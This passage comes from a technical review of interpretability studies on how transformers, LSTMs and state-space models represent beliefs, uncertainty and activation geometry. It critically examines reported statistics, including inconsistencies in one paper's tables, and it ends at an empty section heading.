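A separate line of research measures the whole belief instead of its entropy. It began with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which trained small transformers only to predict the next symbol from one fixed hidden process. Unlike the networks of Aggarwal and colleagues, these never saw a hidden state, so any trace of a belief about hidden states had to come from predicting symbols.

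One of their examples repeats the pattern "0, 1, random digit". An observer who starts without knowing the phase and sees a 1 should give a probability of 2/3 that it was the fixed 1 and 1/3 that it was the random digit. A second 1 shows that the first was the fixed 1, because a random digit is always followed by 0. Only seven beliefs about the phase are possible, and some give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later ones. For example, 0 and 1 are equally likely both before any digits and after "01", but after "01" the observer knows that a 0 and a 1 will follow the random digit.

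The main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states. A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal there. A linear regression from the 64 coordinates of the transformer's final residual stream to the correct beliefs recovered this fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data not used to fit the regression. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the activations, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

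In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so the fractal could reflect only the network's next-symbol predictions. A second process helps separate beliefs from predictions because many of its 36 possible beliefs share a next-symbol prediction. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95) much better than those between predictions (0.31), so the network represented distinctions that mattered only for later symbols. The final layer, where only the next prediction counts, did not contain all of these distinctions, but the regression worked when it used all layers together.

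Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks on Mess3 and on two processes that no classical model with a finite number of hidden states can generate. The title refers to the mathematics that describes these processes compactly, and the networks are ordinary. A linear map from the activations recovered the predicted geometry in both transformers and LSTMs, but errors were much larger for randomly initialised networks.

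This narrows the claim that LSTMs cannot update a belief when the hidden state changes. Mess3's hidden state changes as it runs, so tracking it requires the same kind of update as the wind-tunnel task. But Mess3's probabilities are fixed, so the LSTM can learn them in its weights. Aggarwal and colleagues gave their LSTM new probabilities in every sequence, and it failed to apply them.

### Several hidden processes at once

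The number of directions a network uses to represent a belief depends on how it combines separate uncertainties. Suppose two hidden switches are each on or off, independently. A joint code assigns a probability to each of the four combinations, which takes three free coordinates. A factored code stores one probability per switch, which takes two. Both codes contain the same information when the switches are independent, but the number of coordinates grows much faster in the joint code as more switches are added.

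Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this with five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. They merged the five outputs into one token at each step, so nothing in the text showed that there were five processes. A joint code would vary in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, and a factored one in $5\times2=10$.

| | Directions that hold 95% of the variance |
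|---|---|
| Joint code, predicted | 135 |
| Factored code, predicted | 10 |
| Transformer before training | about 100 |
| Transformer after training | 11 |

The trained transformer closely matched the factored code, even in versions four times as wide, which had ample room for the joint code. Each process had its own pair of directions, nearly perpendicular to those of the other processes. Linear dimension is the right measure here because it distinguishes the two codes. A nearest-neighbour estimate would ideally give ten for both, since only ten numbers vary in either code and the joint code is a curved ten-dimensional surface that spans 242 dimensions.

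One experiment tested whether transformers prefer factored codes even when these lose information, by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and a factored code cannot store these correlations. The transformers still compressed their representations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The representations stayed at that size when there was little noise, but later expanded when there was a lot.

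Part of this preference may come from the output layer, which turns sums of scores into products of probabilities. The probabilities of independent processes also combine by multiplication. For these five processes, the scores for all 432 tokens need at most 12 dimensions, so a joint code in the last layer would be of little use. If so, recurrent networks with the same output layer should also tend to factor, and they partly did. Small plain recurrent networks used ten dimensions, like the transformer. Wider ones and LSTMs had a less distinct cut-off but were still closer to the factored code than to the joint one.

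Real text also comes from many different sources, and only one of them is active in a given document. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, begin with two coins. Suppose one lands heads three times in four and the other one time in four, and someone picks a coin at random and keeps flipping it. After two heads and a tail, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the first coin. If the sources have hidden states of their own, an ideal reasoner has to track both the source and its state, and the full belief is

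$$b=(w_A\,\eta_A,\;w_B\,\eta_B),\qquad w_A+w_B=1,$$

where $w_A$ is the probability of source A and $\eta_A$ is the belief about its state if A is active. As evidence for A builds up, the part of the vector that describes A grows and the part for B shrinks towards zero. For two versions of Mess3, plotting each part separately gives a cone with the fractal as its cross-section.

Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on such a mixture and used a linear map to recover the two cones, with an $R^2$ of about 0.985 on new sequences. An untrained network reached about 0.45, so a high $R^2$ is weaker evidence of learning than it may seem. The trained network also kept all five dimensions of the belief, although the next-symbol probabilities vary in only two.

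The activations also filled fewer dimensions as the evidence came to favour one source. This drop in dimension accompanied successful inference, unlike the LSTM's flat representation in the hidden-state task. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the activations with the exact belief as well as measuring their variance.

### Beliefs learned from the prompt alone

In all of these experiments, the networks were trained on the kind of process they later had to track. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families long strings of letters from 40 unfamiliar hidden processes. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. In the last quarter of each 20,000-token prompt, a linear regression at the best layer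 recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

Much of that fit could come from the last few letters, which are easy to read from the activations and largely determine the belief. To check this, Balcells and colleagues gave the models strings with only short-range patterns and tried to read the same kind of belief from the activations. The regression still did surprisingly well for three of the four families of process, but for most processes it did better on the genuine strings. For two families, the activations also predicted the belief better than the correct next-letter probabilities did, so the activations held information beyond those probabilities.

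When Balcells and colleagues shifted the activations at the last ten positions towards the belief from a different string, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by that belief. Inserting an arbitrary belief did not have this effect. But a belief includes the next-letter probabilities, and the shift may have changed the predictions only through them. It is still unresolved whether models use the rest of the belief to predict later letters.

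*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves the test closer to ordinary language, with a model trained on readable documents in which a hidden variable moves around a ring of eight states. The correct belief about the variable could be read linearly from the residual stream. A control model that had seen the eight states equally often, but without the ring's rules for moving between them, came within about 0.08 of the first model's $R^2$. Most of the readable belief therefore came from recognizing the current state from the text, and only the small remainder is evidence that the model had learned how one state leads to the next.

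## Do prompts on a single subject collapse the value vectors of pretrained models?

Ordinary text has no exact posterior to compare a pretrained model with, but researchers can still look for the geometry seen in the small transformers that Aggarwal and colleagues trained on solvable tasks. In those transformers, PC1 held 84% to 90% of the variance. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that a pretrained model's geometry would be similarly close to a line when all its prompts concern one subject, because prompts on many subjects require several kinds of inference at once.

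The abstract reports that single-subject prompts collapse the value vectors, but the measurements support a weaker claim. When every prompt is about mathematics, two directions usually account for more of the variance. The change differs greatly between models, and the vectors rarely lie close to a line.

### Mixed prompts and mathematics prompts

The mixed set consists of the 75 prompt vectors described earlier, each made from the final token's last-layer values. For the other set, Agarwal and colleagues kept only the mathematics prompts in their pool, then sampled and standardised them in the same way. They ran PCA separately for each model and each set.

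Standardising gives both sets the same total variance, so a higher PC1 share can show only that the vectors' remaining differences lie along fewer directions, not that the vectors moved closer together. The sampling also used each model's own entropy, so the prompts may differ between models.

The detailed comparison covers three models. Pythia-410M was trained on the Pile, a public collection of varied text. Phi-2 was trained on curated textbook-style text and code, and Llama-3.2-1B was trained on web text.

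| Model | PC1, mixed | PC1, mathematics | PC1+PC2, mixed | PC1+PC2, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 79.6% | 58.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Phi-2 | 46.4% | 52.2% | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.6% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 73.6% |

Only Llama's value vectors clearly concentrate in fewer directions when prompts share a single subject. Pythia's already lie almost in a plane with mixed prompts. With single-subject prompts, they spread more evenly within that plane, as over 20 percentage points of variance shift from PC1 to PC2. The participation ratio implied by these shares rises from about 1.5 to 2.0, whereas a collapse would lower it.

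Phi-2's small rise could be chance. The reported 95% interval for Llama's PC1 share on mixed prompts is only ±1.8 points, but 75 prompts from a roughly Gaussian cloud would give about ±7.5. Llama's rise would still be distinguishable from chance with margins that wide.

The paper gives less detail on six other models:

| Model | PC1+PC2, mixed | PC1+PC2, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | about 19% | about 90% |
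| Mistral-7B | 15–20% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 20.4% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14.1% | 39.1% |

The share of variance in the first two components rises in all six models, so a shift toward collapse is common. Pythia-12B and Mistral come closest to the predicted collapse. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, about half or more of the variance still lies outside those two components.

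The results for the two Pythia models are hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the flatness of Pythia-410M to the Pile, whose text they consider relatively uniform. But Pythia-12B was trained on the same text, and with mixed prompts its first two components account for only 19% of the variance.

### The text and the table disagree

The section on Pythia-410M gives a PC1 share of 12% to 25% for mixed prompts and about 81% for mathematics, but the table gives 79.6% and 58.0%. Mathematics prompts therefore sharply collapse the value vectors according to the text, but have the opposite effect according to the table. For mixed prompts, the text also gives a two-component share of 34% for Phi-2 and about 33% for Llama, while the table gives 60.6% and 51.4%.

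These gaps are too large to be rounding or sampling error. The paper may combine results from two analyses, and the figures in the text fit the abstract's claim of a general collapse much better than the table does. Until someone repeats the measurement, the direction of the effect in Pythia-410M is unknown. The approximate figures for Pythia-12B and Mistral also deserve less weight than those with a decimal place and an interval.

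If the 99.7% share were correct, each of the 1,024 standardised coordinates would have to be almost exactly a combination of the same two numbers. Three tight clusters of prompts would have this effect, as would two prompts with extreme values in every coordinate, but neither would have much to do with uncertainty.

### Does PC1 follow uncertainty?

Agarwal and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between PC1 and predictive entropy. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so only the size matters:

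| Model | Mixed | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Phi-2 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | 0.51 |

With 75 prompts, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.23 in 19 cases out of 20, so only Llama's correlation on the mathematics prompts is reliably different from zero. The correlation also fell in all three models, but it should have risen if single-subject prompts isolated an axis for uncertainty. A narrower range of entropies among the mathematics prompts might explain the fall, but the comparison would still provide no evidence for the prediction.

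Some correlation is expected because the last layer computes its value vectors from a residual stream that already contains most of the model's prediction, and the prediction determines the entropy. Llama's 0.59 shows that uncertainty is fairly easy to read at this point in the model, but not whether the model uses that direction to handle uncertainty.

### Fewer subjects also means fewer words

Prompts about mathematics share vocabulary and phrasing as well as a subject. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the effects of the three, and propose matching the word frequencies of the two sets of prompts. They also list prompts without a template as future work, which suggests that the mathematics prompts followed one.

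The problem is severe because each vector comes from a single token. Suppose the identity of the final token accounts for half of the variance. If the prompts end equally often in 25 unrelated tokens, that half spreads over 24 directions, at about 2% each. If they end in two tokens, that half falls along one direction, and PC1 holds at least 50% of the variance, close to Llama's 52.5% for mathematics, even if the model's uncertainty has no effect on the vectors.

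Removing subjects can also raise the share without changing how the model handles any prompt. For example, a third of the variance in the mixed set might lie along an axis common to all subjects, another third might come from differences between subjects, and the rest might be spread thinly. Keeping only one subject would remove the variance between subjects, so the common axis would go from 33% to 50% of the total. Subtracting each subject's average vector from the mixed prompts would test for this. Giving every prompt the same final word would address the other problem.

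### Keys and attention in different architectures

Agarwal and colleagues divide the geometry into static and dynamic parts. The static part consists of concentrated value vectors and nearly perpendicular key directions. The dynamic part is the sharpening of attention from the first layer to the last. They conclude that the static part appears in every architecture they tested, while the dynamic part depends on how freely a model can move information between positions.

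For the keys, they take the matrix that produces a head's key vectors, scale its columns $\hat k_i$ to length one, and average the overlap between them:

$$\frac{1}{d_k(d_k-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\lvert\hat k_i\cdot\hat k_j\rvert .$$

The result is 0 for perpendicular columns. It was 0.034 to 0.051 in most layers of Phi-2, 0.11 to 0.13 in Pythia-410M and 0.15 to 0.18 in Llama-3.2-1B. Agarwal and colleagues regard these values as low, but their paper contains several incompatible baselines for random columns. All three models look well organised compared with a baseline of 0.40 to 0.45, but compared with one of 0.11, Pythia is no better than random and Llama is worse.

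Random vectors with as many coordinates as the residual stream have an overlap of about 0.02. This is the appropriate baseline, and all three models exceed it. Random vectors would have an overlap of 0.40 only if they had about four coordinates. This makes the similar overlap that the paper reports at initialisation puzzling, because models normally start from independent random weights.

Agarwal and colleagues measure sharpening by how far the entropy of the final token's attention weights, averaged over heads, falls from the first layer to the last. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Sliding-window attention lets each position attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks.

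| Model | Design | Training text | Fall in attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | full attention | curated | 86% |
| Pythia-410M | full attention | the Pile | 82% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | full attention | web | 51% |
| Pythia-12B | full attention | the Pile | not steady |
| Qwen2.5-7B | grouped-query | web | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | grouped-query | web | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | grouped-query | web | 24% |
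| Mistral family | grouped-query with sliding window or mixture of experts | web | 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | compressed keys and values, mixture of experts | web | 5% |

The wider table does not show that sharing keys and values greatly reduces sharpening, even though the figures are 82% and 86% for two full-attention models and 31% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B shares keys and values but sharpens more than DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which does not share them. The two Qwen models differ by 41 points although both use grouped-query attention.

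The data cannot separate the effect of design from the effects of model size, depth and training text, which vary along with it. Llama has 16 layers, Pythia-410M has 24 and Phi-2 has 32, and the two models above 80% are also the smaller full-attention models that were not trained on web text. Agarwal and colleagues use the same figures for Phi-2, Pythia and Llama as evidence both that curated text gives sharper attention and that grouped-query attention weakens it.

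Model size may also have no consistent effect of its own. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures a different property, how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances on a tree. Size alone was a poor predictor of this property, and its effect depended on the model family, the subject of the prompts and the layer. Someone comparing single models at a single layer could easily mistake these combined effects for an effect of architecture.

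The explanation for Mistral has a more specific weakness, which is that Mistral-7B's 4,096-token attention window has no effect on shorter prompts. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts replace the feed-forward networks, not the attention heads, so they can affect attention only indirectly.

The two DeepSeek models come closest to a controlled comparison because they share a developer. V2-Lite compresses its keys and values through a shared vector of 512 numbers, which Agarwal and colleagues give as the reason for the drop from 51% to 5%. But V2-Lite is also a mixture-of-experts model and has more parameters, so the two models differ in at least three ways.

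Sharper attention does not necessarily mean better use of evidence either. If a head goes from spreading its attention evenly over 100 tokens to placing 90% of it on the first token, its attention entropy falls by 83%. Many heads do concentrate their attention on the first token this way while retrieving little from it. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* studied pretrained models predicting the flips of biased coins and found that the magnitude of attention had a negligible effect on how well the models updated.

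### Labelled examples with a calculable answer

Agarwal and colleagues also built a task with an explicit formula for the correct uncertainty. Each prompt contains 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 labelled examples, such as "happy is positive" or "sad is negative", and ends with a word to classify. They compared the model's entropy with the formula's, and checked whether PC1 of the prompt vectors correlated with the formula's entropy and with the number of examples. The last two columns are rank correlations, and the first of these ignores the sign.

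| Model | Error in entropy, bits | PC1 and formula's entropy | PC1 and number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Phi-2 | 0.31 | about 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 | about 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.44 | about 0.70 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

In four of the five models, the main direction of variation changes as the prompt supplies more examples. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is the exception. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that its compressed keys and values prevent it from updating, but a single model cannot establish that. The Qwen and DeepSeek results also differ from the others in using last-layer hidden states instead of value vectors.

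The errors in entropy depend heavily on what counts as the right answer, and the paper describes the formula in two ways. In the first, the hidden class is either positive or negative, and each label multiplies the odds by nine. In the second, the hidden quantity $\theta$ is the probability that a word is positive, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a "positive" label has probability $0.1+0.8\,\theta$.

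After eight positive labels, the two-class formula leaves almost no uncertainty about the next word. The other formula gives a probability of 0.89 that the next word is positive, or 0.51 bits of uncertainty. The gap between the two targets is larger than the error of every model in the table except DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Neither formula matches how the researchers made the prompts, because both use only the label counts, not the words. The researchers drew from 50 positive and 50 negative words, and gave each word the label matching its true sentiment 70% of the time. Someone who knew this would classify "happy" by its meaning, and would still have 0.88 bits of uncertainty about its label after any number of examples.

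Three controls test what moves PC1. It still moved steadily when some of the words were replaced with unrelated symbols or tokens, but not when the labels were shuffled among the examples or the evidence was removed. Shuffling keeps the number of examples the same, so the movement is not simply a response to longer prompts.

The shuffling result creates a problem for the Bayesian interpretation. A posterior computed only from label counts stays the same when the labels are shuffled, although Agarwal and colleagues write that shuffling destroys the evidence and returns the posterior to its starting point. A model that followed this posterior should have kept moving along PC1. Since the movement stopped, PC1 more likely reflects how well the labels fit the words' ordinary meanings.

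The replacement control fits this reading if the researchers replaced the labels, as described in a figure caption, because the words would keep their meanings and still be paired consistently with the labels. But in the main text, the sentiment words are replaced. If those words were meaningless, there would be no match between words and labels to detect, and the results of the two controls would be hard to reconcile.

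Other evidence is mixed on whether pretrained models update like an ideal reasoner. In the coin-flip study, they broadly did, and their errors came mainly from wrong initial expectations. According to *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025), transformers systematically violate the martingale property, which requires an ideal reasoner's next forecast to equal the current one on average when the order of the data carries no information.

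### Removing the entropy axis

If the entropy axis is where a model handles its uncertainty, removing it should damage the model's answers. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in Pythia-410M on the labelled-example task. At a given layer, they took PC1 of the value vectors as the axis $u$ and removed each vector's component along it:

$$\tilde v=v-(v\cdot u)\,u .$$

When Agarwal and colleagues removed the axis at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 23 in the same run, the correlation between position on the axis and the model's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07. The model's calibration, meaning its error in entropy and its correlation with the formula, changed by less than 1%. Removing random axes left the geometry intact and slightly improved calibration. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's inference but is not where inference happens.

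The behavioural result counts against a strong causal role for the axis. The geometric result adds little, because the operation guarantees it. After the removal, $\tilde v\cdot u=0$ for every prompt, so no variation along $u$ remains to correlate with entropy. The remaining correlation of 0.07 may come from rounding or from a change of coordinates. The random axes were perpendicular to $u$, so removing them could not change a vector's position along $u$ at the layer where the removal took place. Any axis that correlated with entropy would show the same contrast with random axes, whether or not it had a special role in the model.

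The random control also changes the vectors much less than removing PC1 does, because a random direction in 1,024 dimensions holds on average only about a thousandth of the standardised variance. Matsutani and colleagues avoided this imbalance in their map experiment by matching the size of the random change. Here, such a small change still improved calibration, which suggests that differences of around 1% are noise.

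The answers might also survive for other reasons. The published formula edits only the final token's values, which no other position can attend to when the model predicts the next token, so the edit would barely change the output of a head that attends mostly to earlier words. The residual stream also carries the final token's vector past the attention heads, along with any information the vector contains about uncertainty.

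Agarwal and colleagues tried other changes at layers 12 and 23 separately. Keeping only the component along the axis preserved the correlation with entropy, again by construction. Shifting the values along the axis by one standard deviation changed calibration slightly, while the same shift along a random axis had almost no effect. This is weak evidence that the axis has some influence.

The axis may not closely represent the model's uncertainty. In Pythia-410M, PC1 correlated at about 0.70 with the formula's entropy and 0.86 with the number of examples, but the axis used in these interventions correlated at only about 0.3 with the model's own entropy. One would expect this if the axis mainly tracked how much evidence the prompt contained.

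A straight axis may also be the wrong shape. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions approached the true distribution. Its layer-14 vectors formed one curve as the mean varied and another, perpendicular to it, as the standard deviation varied. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its standard deviation, so the model's vectors can move a long way as the mean changes without any change in uncertainty.

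Sarfati and colleagues then moved the vectors for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700. When the predictions centred on 500, they were much more spread out than intended, so the move had changed the uncertainty as well as the mean. Moving the vectors along the curve instead kept the spread closer to its target. If Pythia stores uncertainty along a similar curve, deleting one straight direction would remove only part of it.

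### A direction that does change the answers

Interventions on single directions do not always leave behaviour unchanged. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied what models predict when the context gives them little to go on. They looked for a direction $d$ which the output matrix $W$ turns into the frequencies of words in ordinary text:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wd)\approx p_{\text{frequency}} .$$

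The fit was close in trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, but not before training. Any final vector can then be written as $y=\lambda d+y_{\text{context}}$, where $\lambda$ measures how much general word frequency contributes to the prediction. In Llama models reading encyclopedia passages, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the text went on. It rose sharply again when the text switched to another article and stayed high when the words were in random order, so $\lambda$ depends on usable information rather than length.

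Liu and colleagues tested the effect of $\lambda$ by rescaling it while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct attempted 1,536 school mathematics problems. Reducing $\lambda$ to 65% of its normal value raised accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%, a net 14.3% reduction in errors. Increasing it made the answers worse, and random changes of the same size never helped. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting of $\lambda$, but the gain was statistically significant in only two.

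This result is consistent with the one for the entropy axis. A change just before the output matrix has to affect the predictions, whereas a change to value vectors must first pass through attention. The two directions also measure different things, since reliance on word frequency is not the same as uncertainty. A model can put nearly all its probability on "the", a common word, or split it between two rare surnames.

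### Replications and replies

No one appears to have independently repeated the single-subject comparison. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) discusses the work as an extension of the solvable-task results to large language models but does not test it. Dalal and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original paper, cite it in the same way. They tested frontier models on their own model-selection tasks and found broadly Bayesian answers, but with a calibration error about 55 times that of a small transformer trained for the purpose. The figure is rough because they had access only to the models' most likely tokens and a few samples, and it describes the models' answers rather than their geometry.

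The nearest parallel comes from *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), which checks whether patterns first found in small models trained on artificial tasks also appear in Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors for prompts from a set of known tasks moved towards the average vector of the matching task, while prompts from outside the set gave vectors nearly perpendicular to all of them. The paper calls this an analogy, not a validation, because a proper test would need the exact posterior over natural-language tasks.

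## Are attention models more collapsed than state-space models on ordinary text?

Attention models are more collapsed by one measure, the share of variance that lies along a single direction. This share is far higher in transformers than in state-space models across the roughly 500,000 token vectors per layer that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz analysed. But a few very long vectors could explain much of the difference, and other tests suggest that the two kinds of model store information in subspaces of similar size.

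### One direction in transformers, many in Mamba

The main comparison covers two transformers (Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B), two state-space models (Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B) and Jamba2, a 3-billion-parameter hybrid that interleaves Mamba and transformer layers. The state-space models had a higher IsoScore and a lower PC1 share than the transformers. They also had a higher RankMe at every depth except the final layers. Llama 3 and Qwen2 resembled the other transformers, and model size hardly affected IsoScore or the PC1 share. Results for Pythia and Mamba varied by about 1% or less across five samples of text, so the choice of text sample does not explain the gap.

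Pythia and Mamba are the better-controlled pair because they share a tokenizer and training text. They still differ in more than attention, since Mamba-1.4B has more layers (48 versus Pythia's 24) and no separate feed-forward networks.

Jamba2 has both attention and Mamba layers, so the two can be compared within one model. At each attention layer RankMe dropped and the PC1 share rose, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. One sentence in the paper has IsoScore rising at the attention layers too, but this is probably a slip, because the same sentence describes the change as a move towards the geometry of transformers, which have low IsoScores. A rise would also be odd mathematically, because IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio, and a PC1 share of $p$ limits the participation ratio to $1/p^2$, which falls as $p$ rises.

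Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that attention is the main cause of the concentration. The Jamba2 pattern supports this, but a transformer layer also contains a feed-forward network, which could produce the rise instead. Separating their effects would require changing one component at a time.

### What does not differ

A model can use a few directions heavily and many others lightly, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested how much information the vectors lose when compressed. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a vector to $r$ numbers and then reconstructs it. They then replaced one token's vector with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

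Narrow bottlenecks damaged Pythia and Mamba in similar ways at every layer except Mamba's last, which was much more sensitive. Without that layer, the correlation between the two models' damage at corresponding depths was 0.86 for $r=64$ and 0.91 for $r=512$. A stricter statistic, which also penalises differences in the amount of damage, gave 0.64 and 0.83, so the match is good for wide bottlenecks but looser for narrow ones.

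The next test used Wikipedia sentences that state facts, such as one that calls *The Simpsons* a sitcom. A linear probe had to identify the word "sitcom" from the vector at its last token. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz limited the probe to $r$ directions by writing its weights as a product of two thin matrices. Pythia and Mamba gave similar accuracy at each $r$. However, the model has just read the answer, so the probe can succeed by recognising the current word. The result shows that word identity takes up a similar number of directions in both models, but it is weaker evidence about facts that a model has to recall.

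Accuracy also fell at similar rates in the two architectures when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed the top principal components, or kept only those. They infer that factual knowledge does not lie mainly in the transformers' dominant direction. This is plausible, but they computed the components separately for each type of fact, so the PC1 they removed may not be the dominant direction across the whole corpus.

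Local neighbourhoods were similar too. For 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz listed each token's ten nearest neighbours in each model, and the lists overlapped heavily at matching depths. Pythia reached this level of agreement with Mamba after 5,000 training steps, about 4% of its training. Pythia's PC1 share and IsoScore took about 25% of training to settle, while its RankMe rose and then fell. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also found that effective rank both rises and falls during training in the Pythia and OLMo families.

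Agreement was weaker when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared the overall arrangement of the vectors. They first rescaled each model's vectors to have equal variance in every direction, so that a dominant direction could not drive the result. Similarity between the models was high on sentences about one type of fact but low on the general corpus. The models may therefore differ in more than one stretched direction, although the rescaling also amplifies faint noise, which would lower the similarity.

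### How different shapes can hold the same information

The size of the subspace that a probe needs does not depend on how much variance lies in it. Suppose a probe $W$ reads a concept from vectors $x$, and an invertible matrix $M$ stretches and shears the whole cloud. Since

$$Wx=(WM^{-1})(Mx),$$

the probe $WM^{-1}$ gives the same answers on the new cloud and has the same rank. The variance shares, by contrast, can change almost without limit.

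For example, take a cloud of points that varies equally along 2,048 directions, and a probe that reads a concept from ten of them. If we stretch one of the other directions until it holds 97% of the variance, the participation ratio falls from 2,048 to about 1.1. RankMe falls only to about 1,240, because it gives more weight to the many small variances. The probe works as before, since it does not use the stretched direction. An autoencoder needs only one of its $r$ numbers to record that direction, leaving $r-1$ for the rest.

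So the two models can have very different PC1 shares and nearly equal probe ranks. But equal ranks do not show that the models compute the same things, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz note that their tests do not establish whether either model uses the subspaces to generate text.

### How the spread of tokens changes with depth

A corpus mixes tokens from many texts, so its spread could come from differences between texts or within each one. The first version of *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) looked within each text, comparing five models by the average cosine similarity between tokens in the same input. Similarity was about 90% in GPT-Neo and 70% in Pythia through most layers, then fell to about 30% near the output in both. In Mamba-2.8B, it stayed near 10% until about layer 40 of 64, then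 rose to 70%.

A shared offset can raise cosine similarity without reducing the number of dimensions, so an expanded version of the study also uses effective rank (RankMe), divided by its largest possible value for the input. The expanded study covers 21 models and seven datasets, ranging from random key–value lists to news and government reports.

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Hoang and colleagues replaced the trained weights of the main linear layers with random ones and measured the rank at the output again.

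| Family | Highest rank at any layer | Share of it left at the output | Output rank with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (6) | 0.48 | 87% | 0.15–0.27 |
| State-space and related models (9) | 0.49 | 55% | 0.63–0.74 |
| Hybrids (6) | 0.50 | 56% | 0.66–0.71 |

The first two columns are averages over the datasets, and the last gives the range across six of them for one kind of random weights. Multiplying the averages gives trained output ranks of about 0.42 for transformers and 0.27 for state-space models. Transformers therefore have the higher output rank after training, whereas with random weights the order is reversed. Training spreads out the tokens in transformers and draws them together in state-space models.

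Two of the three randomisation schemes replaced the token embeddings of state-space models and hybrids but not those of transformers. This difference is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the contrast between trained and random weights also held on average in the third scheme, which kept the embeddings in every model. In addition, in small untrained models built from scratch, the output rank was 0.16 to 0.27 for a transformer and 0.91 for Mamba.

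The first version concluded that similarity between tokens comes from the architecture in transformers and from training in state-space models. The rank results support this but also show that training partly undoes the transformer's initial tendency toward similar tokens. A likely cause of that tendency is that untrained attention heads spread their weights almost evenly, so every late position receives nearly the same average of the text. For Mamba-2, Hoang and colleagues prove that repeated updates can shrink the differences between tokens until the rank approaches 1. Their proof constructs weights that produce this effect, so it doesn't establish that the effect occurs in trained models.

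Designs within the same family also differ widely. The original Mamba models kept 30% and 35% of their peak rank, and the Mamba-2 models kept 35% and 36%. Two versions of the newer Mamba-3 kept 48% and 64%. DeltaNet, which also has a fixed-size state, kept 93%, more than most of the transformers. The transformer Qwen2.5-32B kept only 63%. A fixed-size state therefore does not by itself determine how much diversity a model keeps, and these models also differed in training data.

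Rank is also a poor predictor of what a model can retrieve. Hoang and colleagues compared a pure Mamba-2 model with a hybrid that has attention in 6 of its 64 blocks. The two models were the same size and trained on the same text. Each was given a list of 35 random key–value pairs and a request for one of them. In both models, rank at the output was only about a tenth of its peak. A probe on the final token identified the position of the requested pair 91% of the time in the hybrid and 55% of the time in pure Mamba-2, compared with 9% by chance.

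Hoang and colleagues found results partly similar to Jamba2's in two other hybrids, Zamba2 and Qwen3.5. On the same key–value task, layers with attention did not reduce ordinary effective rank more than the other layers did, but they did reduce a version based on squared singular values, which gives more weight to the strongest directions. Attention thus appears to strengthen the leading directions in several hybrids without necessarily removing the weak ones.

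### Very long vectors at the first token

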